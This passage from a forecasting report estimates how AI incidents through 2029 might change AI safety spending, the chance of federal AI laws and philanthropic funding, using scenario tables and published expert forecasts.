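| Total safety spending, 2029 | $34 billion (10–115) | $35 billion (11–120) | $37 billion (11–125) | $39 billion (8–150) |
| Increase due to incidents, 2027 | None | 3% | 10% | 27% |
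| Increase due to incidents, 2029 | None | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| Safety as a share of developers' compute spending, 2027 | 3.8% (1.5–8) | 3.9% (1.5–8) | 4.1% (1.5–9) | 5.3% (2–12) |
| The same share, 2029 | 3.3% (1–8) | 3.4% (1–8) | 3.5% (1–9) | 4.6% (1.5–12) |

The equivalent share in 2026 is about 4.1%. An incident blamed on one developer would hold the share at that level for a year, but it would then fall almost as far as it would have without the incident. Only a large incident blamed on the whole industry would leave the share higher in 2029 than in 2026.

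The next table is judgement throughout, except that the lags borrow from the history of breach laws.

| | No salient incident | Many small incidents | One developer blamed | Whole industry blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive part of safety spending | 70–90% | 65–85% | 65–85% | 50–80% |
| Who pays most of the extra | Nobody | Developers and companies that use AI | The blamed developer | All developers, then governments |
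| Likely law | State laws already passed | Narrow state laws | Federal testing and reporting duties | Emergency limits, then a federal regulator |
| Lag | Audits in Illinois from 2028 | About a year | One to three years | Weeks for limits, 6 to 18 months for a law |
| Chance of a binding federal law by the end of 2027 | 10% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance by the end of 2029 | 30% | 35% | 55% | 85% |
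| Chance that total safety spending falls in some year because a product closes or revenue drops | 3% | 3% | 5% | 20% |

Without a salient incident, developers would pay about 87% of the total. This case is mainly a reference point, because a world with almost no incidents is unlikely. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. A future without a salient incident would therefore probably still include many small ones.

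**Many small incidents.** At the same growth rate, the index would record about 880 incidents in 2027 and 2,100 in 2029. Developers have usually responded to small failures with a patch, a restriction or nothing, so a tenfold rise in incidents would bring much less than a tenfold response. Companies that use AI would probably react more, as in Tsoy's model.

If one developer were blamed for a major incident, it would pay for most of the response, at least at first. The Next Web reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for its monitoring, though a company can recover a cost later through its general prices. The chance that safety spending would fall at the blamed developer is about 20%, much higher than for the industry, because customers can move to a rival. Cruise shows how quickly a parent company can withdraw money from a unit that has lost the public's trust.

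Some of the response would be symbolic, and different measures of it could conflict. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that watched for catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). It did so in August 2026, the month it announced its new monitoring. Counting staff on teams with "safety" or "preparedness" in their names would have shown a cut, and counting compute a large increase.

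Within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, members of the House had a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This request makes commercial sense for a company blamed for an incident, since a national rule would impose similar costs on its rivals.

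Congress had passed nothing by early December. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, but Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not accept similar limits. Around the same time, President Trump and technology executives agreed on a framework for self-regulation with audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Such an agreement could lead companies to fund some real audits. It also gives legislators a reason to wait, so the forecast puts the chance of a federal law by the end of 2027 at only 30%.

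People might blame the whole AI industry if attackers used models from more than one developer to shut down hospitals in several countries. Every developer would then face the same pressure, so none could lose customers to a rival that looked safer. But the incident could also hold back safety spending by shrinking the industry that pays for it.

By 2029 the incident's two effects on developers' safety spending almost cancel. Without the incident, developers would spend $29.7 billion on safety. Losing a fifth of their business would reduce that to $23.8 billion, but the 40% response, which would have faded to about 25% by then, would raise it back to $29.7 billion. The net increase of $5 billion comes from the law and other payers. If developers lost no business, the same response would raise their safety spending to $37 billion before any law.

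A fall in safety spending is less likely. In 2027 the safety share would rise from 4.1% to 5.3%, so developers' compute spending would have to drop by more than a fifth from its 2026 level to cancel the increase. Long contracts make such a drop difficult. Rijo reports that Anthropic alone has committed to $895.4 billion of compute. If customers left, a developer with such contracts would have idle chips. It could use them for safety research at little additional cost, but it might equally use them to build a model to win the customers back.

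### How likely each case is

Published forecasts help weight the four cases. In May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked AI experts and experienced forecasters about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. According to forecastingresearch's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031.

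In October 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus were much more pessimistic, giving a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. Both thresholds are higher than the panel's, so they cannot explain why the users' forecast was more than twice as high. If the yearly risk is constant, the panel's forecast implies a chance of about 9% for the three years to the end of 2029, and the Metaculus forecast implies about 22%.

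Metaculus users also gave an 80% chance of a malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, which implies about 54% over the same three years. An incident can be salient without doing that much harm, as the Hugging Face break-in was. The weights below are judgements informed by both sources, and each column counts only the most serious case in the period.

| Most serious case | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 |
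|---|---|---|
| No salient incident and few small ones | 10% | 5% |
| Many small incidents | 45% | 20% |
| One developer blamed | 40% | 60% |
| Whole industry blamed | 5% | 15% |

With these weights, incidents raise expected safety spending in 2029 by about 7%, or $2.4 billion. The effect of an incident in 2028 or 2029 would have had less time to fade, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. The increase is still far smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline.

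### Forecasts of regulation and funding

The panel also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would stop or limit the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The four cases imply a 54% chance of a binding federal law in the United States by the end of 2029. The 50% and 54% figures are similar but describe different events, because a government could block a release with powers it already has, and a law could require reports without blocking any release.

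The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came two days after the survey closed. They did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. But they suggest that officials were closer to intervening than the panel's median expert thought, and a panel surveyed after the summer would probably have given higher figures.

Forecasts of funding mostly concern philanthropy. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models what could happen when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can sell shares. In the central scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but organisations can use only $0.92 billion of it well that year. They could not absorb the full amount until 2033. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. It depends on private valuations and on what the donors choose to support.

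This report's forecast assumes $0.4 billion from philanthropists in 2027 and $1 billion in 2029, close to what organisations could use in that model. A serious incident could reduce the value of the donors' shares just as safety work became more urgent. But even if the shares lost 30% of their value, about $4.8 billion would still be available in 2028, five times what organisations could use.

The shortage of people is the more serious limit. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical AI safety staff at specialist organisations has grown by 21% a year. At that rate, the number would rise by 77% in three years, while philanthropic spending would grow fivefold under the forecast. The extra money would have to go to compute, higher pay or people from other fields.

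Philanthropic giving may already exceed the $200 million assumed for 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the total on the website of Longview, which advises large donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Some of that money may be for other causes or later years. If most of it is for AI safety this year, the philanthropic baseline is too low, but correcting it would change the overall total by only a few per cent.

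### Checks that would show the forecast wrong

| What to check | When | Result that would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety share of research compute | End of 2027, without another salient incident | Below 3% or above 9% |
| Combined budgets of government AI institutes | 2027 | Below $0.2 billion or above $0.6 billion |
| Safety job adverts at a blamed developer | Six months after the incident | No rise relative to its other adverts |
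| Extra safety spending at a blamed developer | Two years after the incident | Less than a quarter of the first response left |
| Binding federal law | Two years after an incident blamed on the industry | None |

The first check is the most informative because developers pay for most safety work. The forecast implies that Anthropic's share would fall from 6% to about 5.5% in 2027. Company filings would help only if they gave an amount or a share. Rijo reports that Anthropic added text about AI safety to its amended filing, but a company can rewrite its warnings without spending anything.

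Government budgets are easier to observe but just as easy to misread. In October 2026 Britain announced an additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute, without specifying the period it would cover, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's annual budget from about £66 million to £106 million, but if it all arrived in one year, the budget would nearly triple. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase with the summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those incidents may well have contributed, but the same package also funded chip design and cyber defence, so the government clearly had other aims too.

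The package also includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of this should be left out of a forecast of AI safety spending, since the laboratory protects people from disease more than from AI. When such credits do fund safety work, their face value overstates the cost to the developer. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI sells compute at a 70% margin, at which £200 million of credits would cost about £60 million to supply.

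Counting AI incidents is a poor way to decide which of the four cases has happened. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor can split one incident into several entries when news articles appear weeks apart, while many harms never reach a database. Some incidents also become public late. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to report a break-in to the country's health-care system, according to *Media Monitor*.

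Better forecasts of AI incidents are possible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that forecasters in aviation and epidemiology already estimate how often incidents will happen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* shows how to adapt such methods by dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven, and correcting for late reports. If incidents double while use triples, the technology has become safer per use, but its developer will still have twice as many legal cases to handle.

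No single outcome can refute a forecast of 30%, so judging the legal probabilities will take several incidents. Job adverts would provide evidence sooner. Starting now, a forecaster could count a developer's safety and sales adverts each month. After the next salient incident, they could compare the change in each with the change at rival developers. If safety adverts at the blamed developer rose no faster than its sales adverts, and its monitoring did not expand either, then 30% would be far too high a value for A.
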